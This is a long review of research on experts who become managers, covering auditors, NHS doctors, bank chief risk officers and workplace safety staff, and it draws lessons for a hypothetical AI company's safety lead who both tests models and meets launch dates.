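Eller tried to distinguish auditors who knowingly compromised from those who sincerely changed their beliefs by also asking how responsible Landry was for reporting the fraud. If promotion had changed the auditors' view of the duty, the ratings should have been lower in the versions in which Landry was leaving. They averaged more than 6.9 out of 7 in every version. Eller concludes that auditors on their way to management know their duty and may still fail to do it. By Eller's account, Koonce (2013) had argued in a published *Discussion* of the Rose experiment that the same explanation could fit those results, since auditors could see the situation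 clearly and decide that being less objective was to their advantage.

That conclusion rests on what auditors expect of somebody else. When Eller asked what they would do in Landry's place, they put their own chance of reporting at about 98%, whether or not they had a prospect of promotion. He attributes this to the wish to look good, and an older field experiment that Armstrong describes supports him. An unknown doctor telephoned 22 nurses and ordered an unauthorised drug at twice the dose listed on the box, and 95% of them complied. When researchers described the order to 33 other nurses and nursing students, 94% said they would have refused. The 98% therefore deserves little trust, but the 78% could reflect a low opinion of ambitious colleagues as much as real knowledge of how they behave.

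The Landry case also leaves little room for a sincere change of belief, because the evidence of fraud is fairly strong and the remaining question is whether to report it. A safety lead with two odd test results first has to decide whether there is anything to report. Eller's method would have to include that earlier question, for example by asking auditors with and without the prospect of a promotion to estimate the probability of fraud from unclear records, and paying them for accuracy.

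Other experiments in Eller's review more closely match the safety lead's two duties and her pay. In 2011, de Zwaan, Stewart and Subramaniam found that Australian internal auditors who had helped manage a company's risks were less inclined to report a breakdown in risk management to the board's audit committee. In 2003, Schneider found that more internal auditors chose not to report a breach of accounting rules when their bonus depended on the share price than when they had fixed pay, though owning shares alone had no effect.

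Not every experiment finds that promotion matters. In *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, Chacko (2020) surveyed experienced internal auditors in the United States and India, asking them to rate the risk of fraud and of failed controls. Auditors on the management track and career auditors gave comparable ratings. Chacko asked participants to rate risk, while Eller asked about reporting a fraud that someone had already found. But Rose and colleagues also asked for a judgment and did find an effect, so the type of task can't fully explain the different results.

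### Who receives the report

The experiments give surprisingly little support to the usual remedy for management pressure on auditors, which is to have them report to the board's audit committee, the directors who oversee the company's accounts. The equivalent at an AI company would be a safety lead who reports to a board committee instead of the chief executive.

Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, asked 172 experienced internal auditors to assess the risk of fraud in a company. The auditors gave lower ratings when they reported to the audit committee than when they reported to management. They saw more personal danger in reporting a high risk to the committee. Such a report may embarrass the people the auditor works with every day, while a manager who is warned directly can fix the problem privately.

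In their 2013 experiment, Rose and colleagues also varied how much control the board had over promotions into senior management. Giving the board more control made auditors even less objective, although it left management less able to block their careers. Auditors who hope for a senior post may not want the board to know them mainly for quarrelling with management, but the result does not establish this.

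Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground and reporting lines*, studied both influences together. They gave 79 internal auditors from the gaming industry a case about a major investment on which management and the audit committee disagreed. Each auditor rated the business risks and then recommended for or against the investment.

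When internal audit was a training ground, auditors who reported to management gave risk ratings closer to what management wanted than auditors who reported to the committee did. When it was not, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. This supports the usual remedy of having auditors report to the committee, because the auditors most likely to be under pressure gave it less slanted ratings. But auditors in the training-ground version also made more favourable recommendations, as management preferred, and auditors overall were unexpectedly more favourable when advising the committee than when advising management.

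A board that wants to know what its safety lead thinks might therefore ask for her risk estimates separately from her recommendation, since the two can move in different directions. In Chacko's experiment, the reporting line made no significant difference for either kind of auditor. Together, these results make it unsafe to assume that reporting to the board will protect an expert's judgment. They provide less evidence about whether it would protect her job or whether the board would act on a warning.

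### From a short case to a real office

Eller's participants took about 10 to 12 minutes to finish, and Armstrong's boards met for 45 minutes. The money at stake was a few dollars in the valuation experiments and up to $200 in the coin tosses. None of these experiments studied chief risk officers, safety engineers or the safety leads of AI companies.

It is hard to say whether the experiments overstate or understate the effect of a real executive's role. A real executive holds the role for years, makes friends among the people who want the launch, and may own a lot of shares, all of which could make the effect stronger. But she also has time to consult others, and she may be thinking of real victims or a court case if she gets it wrong, which could make the effect weaker.

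A more basic limit is that these experiments can detect the damage done by a role, but not the main expected benefits of promoting a safety expert, which are that she would learn more as an executive and would no longer have to convince the chief executive. The experiments cannot detect these benefits because they give everyone the same facts, in order to isolate the role, and leave out the chief executive.

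### Power and advice

Authority may affect judgment even when there is no launch date to meet. In 2011 Kelly See and three colleagues published four studies on this in *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy*. In one, working professionals rated their own power, and their co-workers rated how readily they took advice. In another, participants described how powerful they were, made estimates, and could revise them after seeing someone else's. The last two studies were experiments in which the researchers made some participants feel more powerful than others.

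In all four experiments, people with more power took less advice, and the evidence suggested that this was partly because they were more confident in their own judgment. In the last one, their revised answers were also less accurate.

Suppose the safety lead thinks the model needs six more weeks of testing, and one of her testers, who has looked at the odd results more closely, thinks it needs ten. As an adviser, she might ask for eight. If authority makes her surer of herself, she might move only to seven. She would presumably also give less weight to the head of sales, who says two weeks would be plenty, so the effect need not favour an early launch. Taking away her commercial duties would not remove the effect, because the holder of a separate control post also has power over the launch.

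## Surveys and interviews with experts who became managers

A doctor who has run a hospital department for five years knows things about being both a doctor and a manager that researchers could not learn from a 45-minute experiment. Psychologists have mostly studied such people with questionnaires, which they can send to thousands of employees and score. Organisation researchers have preferred long interviews with a few dozen doctors, risk managers or safety staff.

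### Measuring role conflict

Most of these surveys are based on a 1970 questionnaire by Rizzo, House and Lirtzman, who tested it on managers. According to QIC-WD, it has eight statements about role conflict and six about role ambiguity. Respondents rate how well each statement fits their job, typically from 1 to 7. One of the conflict statements is "I receive incompatible requests from two or more people." Another, which appears in McGraw Hill's classroom version, *Self Exercise*, is "I work with two or more groups who operate quite differently."

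A safety lead who also runs launches would probably agree with both statements. But an interpreter, who works with very different groups all day, might also agree, even if they have no trouble satisfying those groups.

Critics in the early 1980s also objected to the wording because the conflict statements mostly describe annoyances, while the ambiguity statements mostly describe comforts, such as "I know exactly what is expected of me", and are scored in reverse. Someone who circles high numbers throughout therefore scores high on role conflict and low on ambiguity, whatever the job is like. Jackson and Schuler considered this criticism and judged the scales satisfactory, though Schuler had co-written both of the evaluations they relied on. In the scales' favour, *An Analysis of Role Conflict and Ambiguity Scales*, a test on 540 people in five samples, found that the wish to look good affected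 answers about ambiguity but not those about conflict.

A bigger drawback for safety work is that the questionnaire gives one score for all types of role conflict. A safety lead who gets contradictory emails can have the same score as one who approves launches she believes are unsafe. *Development of a Measure of Role Conflict* describes an attempt to measure the four types separately, including person-role conflict. The researchers started with 224 statements and cut them to 43, but the answers fell into three groups instead of four.

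### What the scores go with

Jackson and Schuler's 1985 meta-analysis pooled the results of 96 articles. A correlation of 0 means two scores are unrelated, and 1 or −1 means one predicts the other perfectly. The last column of the table gives correlations corrected for imprecise questionnaires and for samples whose members differ too little from one another.

| Correlation of role conflict with | People | As observed | Corrected |
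|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 6,314 | −0.31 | −0.48 |
| Tension or anxiety | 4,035 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Intention to leave | 1,915 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Performance, rated by others | 3,119 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Performance, objective measures | 769 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

People with more role conflict tend to be unhappier, tenser and readier to leave, but they do their jobs about as well as anyone else. Role conflict accounts for about 23% of the variation in job satisfaction by the corrected figure (0.48 squared) and about 10% by the observed figure. It may cause less than that, because most of the studies measured everything at one time, and a person who already dislikes the job may be quicker to call two requests incompatible.

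Sawhney and colleagues published a much larger meta-analysis of 515 studies in 2026. *Not all workplace stress is created equal*, a newsletter article from Perspectives on Leadership, reports that role conflict was the strongest driver of burnout and of plans to leave, ahead of role ambiguity and overwork. Role ambiguity did far more damage to task performance, accounting for over 80% of the variation that the three problems together explained. A company that wants its safety lead to do the job well could therefore start by writing down which decisions she has the authority to make.

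Promotion does not seem to relieve role conflict much. In Jackson and Schuler's data, the corrected correlation between rank and role conflict was only −0.07. The average correlation between role conflict and autonomy, or freedom in how to do one's work, was zero, but it varied across samples much more than chance would explain. More autonomy apparently went with more role conflict in some workplaces and less in others. Jackson and Schuler could not test why.

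None of these figures measures safety. "Performance" in such studies is often a supervisor's rating, and a chief executive might rate a safety lead more highly for cutting the test plan and shipping on time. Distress is also a poor measure of safety. One safety lead might sleep badly because she has postponed a launch and the head of sales no longer speaks to her, while her counterpart at a rival company has come to dismiss odd results as noise and enjoys the job. The first would score worse on the questionnaire even though her company's models would be safer.

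### Willing and reluctant managers

In *Hybrid manager-professionals' identity work* (2015), McGivern, Currie and colleagues analysed interviews with 43 doctors who held or had held management posts in the English National Health Service (NHS). The interviews came from three studies carried out between 2003 and 2009.

They classed 23 of the doctors as "incidental hybrids". These doctors had usually taken the post because colleagues pressed them, because the department was in trouble, or because they were the senior person there. They still thought of themselves as doctors and used the post to protect other doctors from management. Another 19 were "willing hybrids", who had enjoyed organising things since early in their careers or had come to enjoy it later. They saw management as part of their profession and expected to stay in it. One doctor fell between the groups. Pajdzik et al., who reviewed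 64 articles on lawyers, nurses, auditors and other professionals, also separate passive from active ways of combining the roles, and add a category for people who refuse the role altogether.

In the interviews, the incidental hybrids did not come across as better guardians of safety than the willing hybrids, even though they had given up less of their professional outlook. After scandals over deaths in English medicine, the NHS introduced yearly appraisals in which a senior doctor reviews another doctor's practice. One incidental hybrid described running these appraisals "like a parallel universe". He filled in the forms to satisfy the managers and left his colleagues to get on with their work, while keeping an informal eye on them. A willing hybrid, by contrast, had data showing that some surgeons needed to change how they operated. When they tried to put off the discussion until they were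 in the pub, he told them to challenge the figures or accept them.

In that hospital system, part of the danger came from doctors who shielded one another, and becoming managers gave some of them a reason to stop. The safety lead's case is different because her second duty is to meet a launch date, which gives her no reason to look harder at anyone's work. But she too may be protecting her team's habits when she thinks she is protecting the public.

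Incidental hybrids were often clinical directors, who run a group of hospital departments, while willing hybrids more often held higher posts such as medical director. McGivern and colleagues think this was mostly because many clinical directors had decided against going higher for fear of losing their identity as doctors, rather than because higher office had turned doctors into managers. That is plausible, but it rests on the doctors' accounts of their own past choices, which McGivern and colleagues admit may be justifications after the event, and nobody had interviewed the same doctors before they took office.

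### Colleagues and clinical work

Going into management strains doctors' relations with other doctors. McGivern and colleagues interviewed doctors who had been told that they were going over "to the dark side" or had become "a poacher turned gamekeeper". One feared being seen as a "management nark", because colleagues would then stop supporting him. This matters for safety, because a director whom nobody trusts is likely to hear about problems late.

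Many doctors who become managers try to keep their standing by continuing to treat patients. Spehar, Frich and Kjekshus (2015), in *Professional identity and role transitions in clinical managers*, interviewed and observed 30 clinicians in management posts in Norwegian hospitals. The doctors had trouble reconciling the two roles and kept doing clinical work, partly because they found it satisfying and partly because it earned them respect from other doctors. Nurses moved into management faster and more happily. Joffe and MacKenzie-Davey (2012), in *The problem of identity in hybrid managers*, found that medical directors also valued their clinical credibility, partly because it set them apart from managers, whom doctors held in low regard.

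Clinical work also keeps doctors' knowledge up to date, but those who become managers have less and less time for it. One medical director told McGivern's team that he hardly practised medicine any more and was content with that. *Hybrid Managers in Higher Education*, a pilot study with nine interviews, cites earlier work in which university heads of department had too little time for the research that had helped them get the job. In older British universities, heads usually serve four or five years and then return to being ordinary colleagues, which limits how much research time they lose. A safety lead's knowledge of AI models probably dates faster than a surgeon's knowledge of surgery. After two years without running tests herself, she may have to rely on the testers, or on the engineers who want to launch, to tell her what an odd result means.

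Gilbert and colleagues held six focus groups with 43 physician-managers, medical directors and the non-medical managers who worked alongside them. The groups understood and agreed on what a physician-manager was supposed to do, and the role conflict came from organisational constraints that kept physician-managers from doing it. This finding is a useful corrective to studies that treat role conflict as a problem of identity, because a hospital can remove some constraints without changing how anyone feels about being a doctor.

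### Help with the double role

The most detailed account of what makes the double role workable comes from a Dutch university hospital. *Interactive Identity Work of Professionals in Management* (Sartirana, Currie and Noordegraaf) reports on 29 interviews from 2012. Seven were with clinical directors, who had held the job for four and a half years on average. The others were with executives, nurses, finance managers and other staff who worked with the directors, so the study does not depend only on what the directors said about themselves.

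Each director chaired a team with a care manager (usually a nurse), a finance manager and a research manager, all formally of equal rank. The finance managers explained budgets and payment rules, and the nurses showed the doctors how to organise care around patients. One director said that 90% of what he knew about running the department came from other managers. Some directors also had outside coaches or regular talks with a predecessor.

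Support from the hospital's board mattered just as much. One director said that without the board's full support for difficult decisions, "you're not going to be successful". In earlier years, a famous professor who wanted more operating time could go straight to the board's chairman, which left the clinical director with little authority beyond the title. A safety lead would be in the same position if the head of sales could get a launch approved by going straight to the chief executive.

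One director received the same support as the others but still regarded himself as a doctor on loan and intended to go back. In *Beyond hybrid professionals*, Sartirana found that formal support at an Italian hospital mainly helped doctors who already wanted a management role. Reluctant doctors came to accept it through contact with doctors from other specialties, which became easier when the hospital moved into a new building and placed their offices side by side.

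Sartirana and colleagues count a director's change of identity as a success. One nurse manager recalled "very big discussions" with her clinical director, who also had "some serious talks" with the head of the board. A year later, she and a colleague were "happily surprised" at how he had developed. He may have learned to see the whole department instead of only his own specialty. But if a safety lead had similar talks with the chief executive about her objections, and everyone was pleased with how she had developed a year later, an outsider would want to know what had happened to the objections.

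### How risk managers gained influence

Risk managers in banks, unlike doctors or engineers, rarely do hands-on work that would earn them respect from the traders, so they have to make people want their advice. Between 2001 and 2010, the management researcher Anette Mikes studied how they do this, using detailed case studies of two banks and 53 interviews at five others.

In some of the banks, the risk managers were what she calls quantitative enthusiasts, who trusted their models and kept to risks they could measure. This gave them a clearly defined role and made them seem objective, but they had little to say about dangers the models left out. In other banks, the risk managers were quantitative sceptics, who treated the numbers as a starting point and offered senior managers scenarios and opinions about what might go wrong. They became more involved in discussions of strategy, but they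 could no longer defend their advice with a number that anyone could check, and it became harder to say where their advice ended and the business decision began.

The safety lead faces the same choice with her two odd results. She can report only that the model passed 38 of 40 tests, or she can say that the two failures worry her more than the score suggests. The second statement is more useful to a chief executive who trusts her, but one who doesn't can dismiss it much more easily.

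Mikes also spent five years following the risk teams of two British banks with Matthew Hall and Yuval Millo. They called the banks Saxon and Anglo. The two teams formally had equal influence, but Saxon's took part in important decisions throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its specialty. The researchers attributed the difference to the work of Saxon's risk managers, who looked for new places to apply their expertise, built tools that other people could use, took in what colleagues knew, and translated technical material for decision makers. When risk managers simplify a tool for the business managers it is meant to restrain, and let them help shape it, those managers are more likely to accept it, but they also get a chance to weaken it.

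In another study, Mikes looked at two chief risk officers outside banking, one at a toy maker and the other at an electricity company. Both had small budgets and limited formal authority, and left the handling of risks to the business managers. They became influential by getting those managers to talk regularly about what could go wrong. They had years to show that their warnings were worth hearing, and neither was trying to stop an imminent launch. Crawford and Sobel's model, in which a biased expert's advice conveys only a rough range, makes this kind of success unlikely, but it covers only a single conversation.

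### Safety staff in adviser posts

Most workplace safety professionals also depend on persuasion. David Provan, Andrew Rae and Sidney Dekker studied them in Australia by interviewing them and watching them work. The title of one of their papers, *Benefactor or Burden*, refers to a worry among safety professionals, who see themselves as protecting people but suspect that others see them as a nuisance. The researchers also distinguish "safety work", such as audits, forms and meetings, from "the safety of work", meaning whether the job has become less dangerous. A safety professional can spend all day on safety work without affecting the safety of work. Managers can see and count safety work, so a safety lead with little time has a reason to do it first.

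Interview studies at AI companies have mostly covered staff who work on fairness, transparency and similar matters. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mainly current or former members of teams doing this work at technology companies. The interviews predate the safety frameworks that frontier AI companies now publish, so the study is best read as an account of an earlier period.

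These staff were advisers, usually with no power to require changes before a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and often consulted them only after the model had been trained. Teams were friendly but said they had to launch. One former ethics worker said sometimes no vice-president would back her team when it got in the way of someone's product. An intern had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, and never found any. He had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising.

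A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem just before a launch and had to tell the team to stop, with no protection if they reacted badly. He thought the people in that position were often too junior for such decisions. His account is a good argument for giving safety staff more authority, and nothing in the interviews suggests that the advisers would have preferred to go without it.

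Companies have since become more formal about this work. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. The recent studies describe mandatory checklists, internal audits and oversight committees, while earlier ones described principles that had little effect on daily work. But more than 120 of the 161 report that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so this criticism comes partly from inside the industry.

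The review has little on safety leads who can stop a launch. Interviews were the main method in its 161 studies, and only two studies used controlled experiments. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics experts and interviewed 17, but it covered the use of human research in their field, not role conflict. Researchers have therefore hardly begun to ask AI safety executives about their experience of holding authority, although they have asked AI ethics advisers about working without it.

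### Adopting the employer's terms

Experts in all these occupations spend much of their time explaining specialist work to people outside the specialty. Doctors explain budgets to surgeons and surgery to accountants, and risk managers explain their models in terms a board can use. One AI ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers, because the words were loaded. Instead, she adopted the company's jargon and offered to help the engineers make a better product.

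She had no authority over the launch and no commercial target. So experts can start speaking in their employer's terms without holding a combined post. Advisers may have more reason to do it, because they get nothing done unless someone else agrees, whereas an expert with authority could say bluntly that a model is unfair. Calling every problem a matter of product quality is dangerous because some problems do not affect quality as customers see it. For example, a model that helps one user in a million attack a computer network may be an excellent product for everyone else.

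The interviews with doctors sometimes show a change in views as well as vocabulary. One clinical director told McGivern and colleagues that his new post had made him notice colleagues who did not do their share of the work, and that he now got his "sensible opinions" from the medical director, the chief executive and his general manager. A medical director said he did not think of the limit on emergency waiting times as a government target, since he would not want his grandmother to wait more than 12 hours.

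The medical director may have learned something true about patients that he had missed when he saw them one at a time, or he may have adopted the government's priorities and then found a good reason for them. To find out which, researchers would need to study his decisions rather than interview him again. They could, for instance, give the same difficult cases to him and to a similar doctor who stayed in the clinic, once before his promotion and again two years after it.

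Interviewers also miss many of the people for whom the double role went worst, because people who have resigned are harder to find and those still in the job may not be free to talk. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who agreed refused to be recorded.

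## Statistical studies of risk officers, doctors and lawyers in senior posts

Since about 2010, economists and management researchers have tried to measure the effects of giving experts more authority in organisations. They collect records on many banks, hospitals or companies and compare how senior the expert was in each with its later results, measured by a bank's losses, a hospital's quality of care or how often a company broke the rules.

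These studies are all hard to interpret because organisations choose how much authority to give their experts. If AI companies with a safety lead on the executive committee had fewer accidents, the safety leads might be preventing them. Or cautious chief executives might both promote safety leads and launch products carefully, in which case the companies would have had just as few accidents if the safety leads had stayed advisers.

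### Risk officers with rank and pay

The best-known of these studies is about American banks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, read the annual filings of 72 bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the assets in the US banking system. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they combined six facts about a bank into a Risk Management Index:

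- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the person's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

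They did not choose the weights themselves. They used principal component analysis, a standard method that gives the most weight to items that tend to occur together. (Companies only have to disclose the pay of their top five executives, so for a risk officer outside the top five, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed a figure just below the fifth.)

Risk officers became much more common and more senior. In 1994, 40% of the banks had one, and by 2008 all of them did. The share of the banks with a risk officer among their five best-paid executives rose from 11% in 1994 to 44% in 2009.

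Ellul and Yerramilli measured each bank's tail risk, the average loss on its shares during the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days). Tail risk averaged 4.7% a day. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, a fairly typical difference between banks, its tail risk the next year was about 13% lower, which would reduce the average to about 4.1%. A simpler comparison between banks gave a reduction of about 5%.

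Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and their tail risk was about 11% lower for each standard deviation increase in the index. In normal years, a higher index did not go with better share returns, so a bank could have paid for a strong risk officer for a decade without any benefit to its share price.

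Ellul and Yerramilli's 13% figure comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, so a permanently cautious culture cannot explain it. But a bank can become more cautious and then both promote its risk officer and cut its risks. To allow for this, they predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had raised theirs between 1998 and 2000, after the Russian financial crisis. A higher predicted index was still associated with lower risk. However, this method works only if the other banks' decisions had no other connection with the bank's later risk, which may not hold because banks of similar size are often in similar businesses. Ellul and Yerramilli think that both explanations are true in practice and very difficult to separate.

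Another of their results suggests that culture matters a lot. The banks with the highest tail risk in 1998 had lower index scores over the following decade, and they did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks did. If banks treated risk officers as a remedy for danger, the banks that had just been hurt should have strengthened their risk management the most.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In Ellul and Yerramilli's 2010 version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which covered 74 banks and fewer years, a one-standard-deviation rise in the index went with a fall in tail risk equal to about 60% of the average. That version measured tail risk on the stock market's worst days instead of the bank's own, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the difference is large. It also reported that banks with a high index held fewer risky mortgage securities and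 traded fewer derivatives during the crisis. In the 2012 version, neither result was significant once they controlled more flexibly for bank size.

The most important results for the safety lead come from the study's supplementary tests, which separated the risk officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's risk committee. Higher relative pay before the crisis was associated mainly with higher profits during it, while lower tail risk and a smaller share of bad loans were associated mainly with a better board committee. In comparisons of each bank with itself over time, neither measure was significantly linked to tail risk. The study is therefore decent evidence that something about well-organised risk management is associated with lower risk, but much weaker evidence that the officer's own status is.

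Ellul and Yerramilli cite a study of mortgage lenders that bears more directly on the risk manager as an individual. Keys and colleagues found in 2009 that fewer of a lender's mortgages defaulted when the risk manager received a larger share of the pay going to the top five executives. Here too, lenders set the pay themselves, so the larger share may not have caused the lower default rate.

### The risk officer's boss

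The index does not record whether the risk officer reported to the chief executive or to the board. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied this reporting line in a sample of American banks in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, using the banks' governance in 2006 to explain their results from July 2007 to December 2008.

Aebi and colleagues mainly measured the return to someone who bought a bank's shares at the start of the study period and held them throughout. Among the 85 banks with full information, $100 of shares was worth an average of about $74 at the end. They estimated that, compared with otherwise similar banks, it would have been worth about $24 more at a bank whose risk officer reported to the board, and about $28 less at one whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. Return on equity, a measure of profit, showed the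 same pattern.

These differences are very large, and they fit the intuition that a chief executive who wants growth will not pass on bad news. But only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of those six did $60 worse than expected for an unrelated reason, that alone would account for about $10 of the $28. The statistical model also used 16 explanatory variables for just 85 banks. Aebi and colleagues say they could not reliably rule out hidden differences between the banks, such as a board that was already unusually attentive and so wanted to hear from the risk officer directly.

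Their other findings suggest that a bank should not be judged by its organisation chart. Having the risk officer on the executive board made no significant difference to share returns. Banks with a risk committee had lower returns, unless the committee met often. In their main model, a committee had to meet more than six times a year before the estimated benefit of its meetings outweighed the lower returns associated with having one, and the average committee met about four times. Some banks in trouble had probably set up committees that did very little, since it is hard to believe that setting up a committee would itself lower returns.

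The auditing experiments gave mixed results on reporting to the board, and 13 banks are too few to settle the question. Share returns are also an odd measure of safety. Aebi and colleagues suggest that a risk officer who answers to the board may cost shareholders money in good years, because the bank turns down risks that its competitors take. An AI company's investors could make the same complaint, possibly correctly, about a safety lead who answers to the board.

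### Risk officers required by law

After the crisis, the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules regulators later issued under it required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer reporting to both the chief executive and the committee.

A law like this can help with the problem of choice, because appointing a risk officer under legal pressure is not evidence that a bank is cautious. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) therefore compared large banks that already had the committee or officer when the Act passed with large banks that had to add one, over the period from 2005 to 2015. It subtracted the change in risk in one group from the change in the other. Both groups also faced the Act's other new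 rules, so the effect of those rules should roughly cancel out.

Daily share-price swings became smaller in both groups after 2010. They shrank no more at banks that had to add a risk committee than at the comparison banks. At banks that had to add a risk officer, they ended up larger than the comparison implied, by about 23% of the typical level. Tail risk showed a similar pattern.

The evidence that the new officers made their banks more dangerous is weak. Most large banks already complied, so only 14 had to add a committee and only four had to add a risk officer. The banks that already had these arrangements had also seen a larger jump in risk during the crisis, so their risk could fall more afterwards, which would make the other banks look worse by comparison. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the increase in share-price swings was no longer significant. The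 four banks that added a risk officer also showed no significant rise in derivatives trading or in their estimated chance of default.

The researchers also compared banks just above and just below the $10 billion line, which should differ mainly in whether the law requires them to have a committee. They again found no significant difference in risk. They could not make this comparison for risk officers because hardly any usable banks were close to $50 billion.

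Balasubramanyan and colleagues conclude that requiring a committee or a risk officer had no causal effect on risk. That conclusion is reasonable for committees, although 14 banks are too few to rule out a modest benefit. It is weaker for risk officers, because four banks cannot show much in either direction.

### Status a bank chose and a post the law imposed

Ellul and Yerramilli found lower risk at banks with strong risk management, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no benefit from requiring banks to appoint people to manage risk. Both findings can be right, because having strong risk management is different from being required to appoint risk managers.

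The Risk Management Index rises when a bank makes its risk officer an executive, pays that person well and puts someone with financial experience on the risk committee. These are mostly signs that the bank intends to listen to its risk officer. Dodd-Frank required a risk officer with some relevant experience and a reporting line, so a reluctant bank could comply by appointing someone its traders would ignore. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that JPMorgan Chase had both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer when its London investment office lost $6 billion in 2012.

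The two teams also counted risk officers differently. Ellul and Yerramilli included chief credit officers and similar executives who were responsible for risk across the whole bank, which is why they found one at every bank by 2008. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted only executives with "risk" in their title, and found that four of the largest banks still had none in 2010. Some of the four may already have had someone doing the job, in which case the law changed little more than that person's title.

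How a regulator should respond depends on why the banks with a high index were safer. If the risk officer's status reduced risk, Dodd-Frank required too little, and a law that also protected the officer's pay or made dismissal harder might work. If cautious banks simply tend to give risk officers high status and also take less risk, even the stronger law could fail, because a reluctant bank would look for someone agreeable to fill the protected post. Nobody has the data to choose confidently between these explanations. The supplementary test that predicted each bank's index from its peers supports the view that status reduced risk, but the failure of the worst-hit banks to strengthen their controls after 1998 supports the view that cautious banks were safer anyway.

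Outsiders can learn something about an AI company's intentions when it voluntarily promotes its safety lead. They learn much less from the title once a law or a nervous investor requires every company to make the same promotion.

### Risk officers who favoured risk

The studies above found at worst that risk officers had no effect, but Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017) argue in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that appointing one could increase risk. They studied 157 large American banks between 1995 and 2010 and found that, after appointing a chief risk officer, banks increased their holdings of new and complex derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else).

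That comparison is unfair to the risk officers, because Pernell and her colleagues' explanation does not require any of them to be reckless. Many risk officers came to the job believing that a bank should earn the highest return for the risk it was allowed to take, so they thought a bank that stayed well below its limits was wasting money. In the American Sociological Association's press release, Pernell says that risk officers came to think the margin for error did not serve shareholders, and used derivatives to raise risk to the edge of what was allowed.

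A safety lead could reason in the same way. If her company's safety framework allows a release when a model scores below 20% on a test of dangerous skills, and the new model scores 19%, she might see another month of testing as a waste. She would be following the framework exactly, but would have stopped asking whether 20% was the right threshold.

The other explanation Pernell and her colleagues suggest is that once a bank had a risk officer, its other managers felt freer to take risks, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. This could happen even if the risk officer did excellent work, and it resembles the worry that engineers will leave safety to the safety department.

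As with the other bank studies, cause and effect could run the other way, because a bank that plans to expand in derivatives has good reason to hire a risk officer first. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations had higher index scores. Banks also use derivatives as insurance, so holding more of them is not always more dangerous. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks that traded more derivatives had very slightly lower tail risk. The study is still valuable because it allows the expert's aims to vary, whereas most of this literature assumes that a risk officer wants less risk.

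### Doctors in charge of hospitals

A hospital's chief executive is responsible for both the budget and the quality of care. Amanda Goodall, who helped develop the theory of expert leadership, wanted to know whether hospitals do better when a doctor holds the post.

In *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, Goodall (2011) studied the top 100 hospitals in each of three specialties from a 2009 media ranking of American hospitals: cancer, digestive disorders, and heart care and heart surgery. She traced the careers of the 300 chief executives by hand and sorted them into doctors and non-doctors. Hospitals led by doctors had quality scores about 25% higher, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study finds hospitals run by physicians have higher quality scores*.

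The study compares hospitals at one moment, so it cannot show whether quality rose after a doctor took over. In *Should physicians manage hospitals?*, Goodall notes that nobody can assign chief executives to hospitals at random, and suggests that the richest and most prestigious hospitals have the widest choice of candidates. If those hospitals usually choose doctors, their choices show what well-informed employers prefer, but the hospitals may also have been excellent before the doctors arrived. All the hospitals in the sample were highly ranked, so the study cannot show whether a doctor would help a bad one. The ranking also relied partly on specialists' opinions of each hospital, and specialists may think better of a hospital run by a fellow doctor.

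In *Clinicians on the board*, Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas (2013) used three years of data on NHS hospital trusts in England and found that trusts with a higher percentage of clinicians on the board received better official quality ratings. The link was strongest for doctors and much weaker for nurses and other clinical professions. They also tested whether successful hospitals attracted more doctors to their boards, and did not think this explained the result.

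NHS trusts already had to have a medical director on the board, so the number of doctors on boards varied largely because some trusts had gone beyond the minimum, as the high-scoring banks had. The study supports the idea that doctors on boards are useful, but does not show what would happen if the government required more of them.

Later results are less encouraging. *Does physician leadership affect hospital quality, operational efficiency, and financial performance?* (Tasi, Keswani and Bozic, 2019) compared the 115 largest American hospitals. Those led by doctors again had higher quality ratings, but their financial performance was no different, which at least suggests that the higher quality did not visibly hurt their finances.

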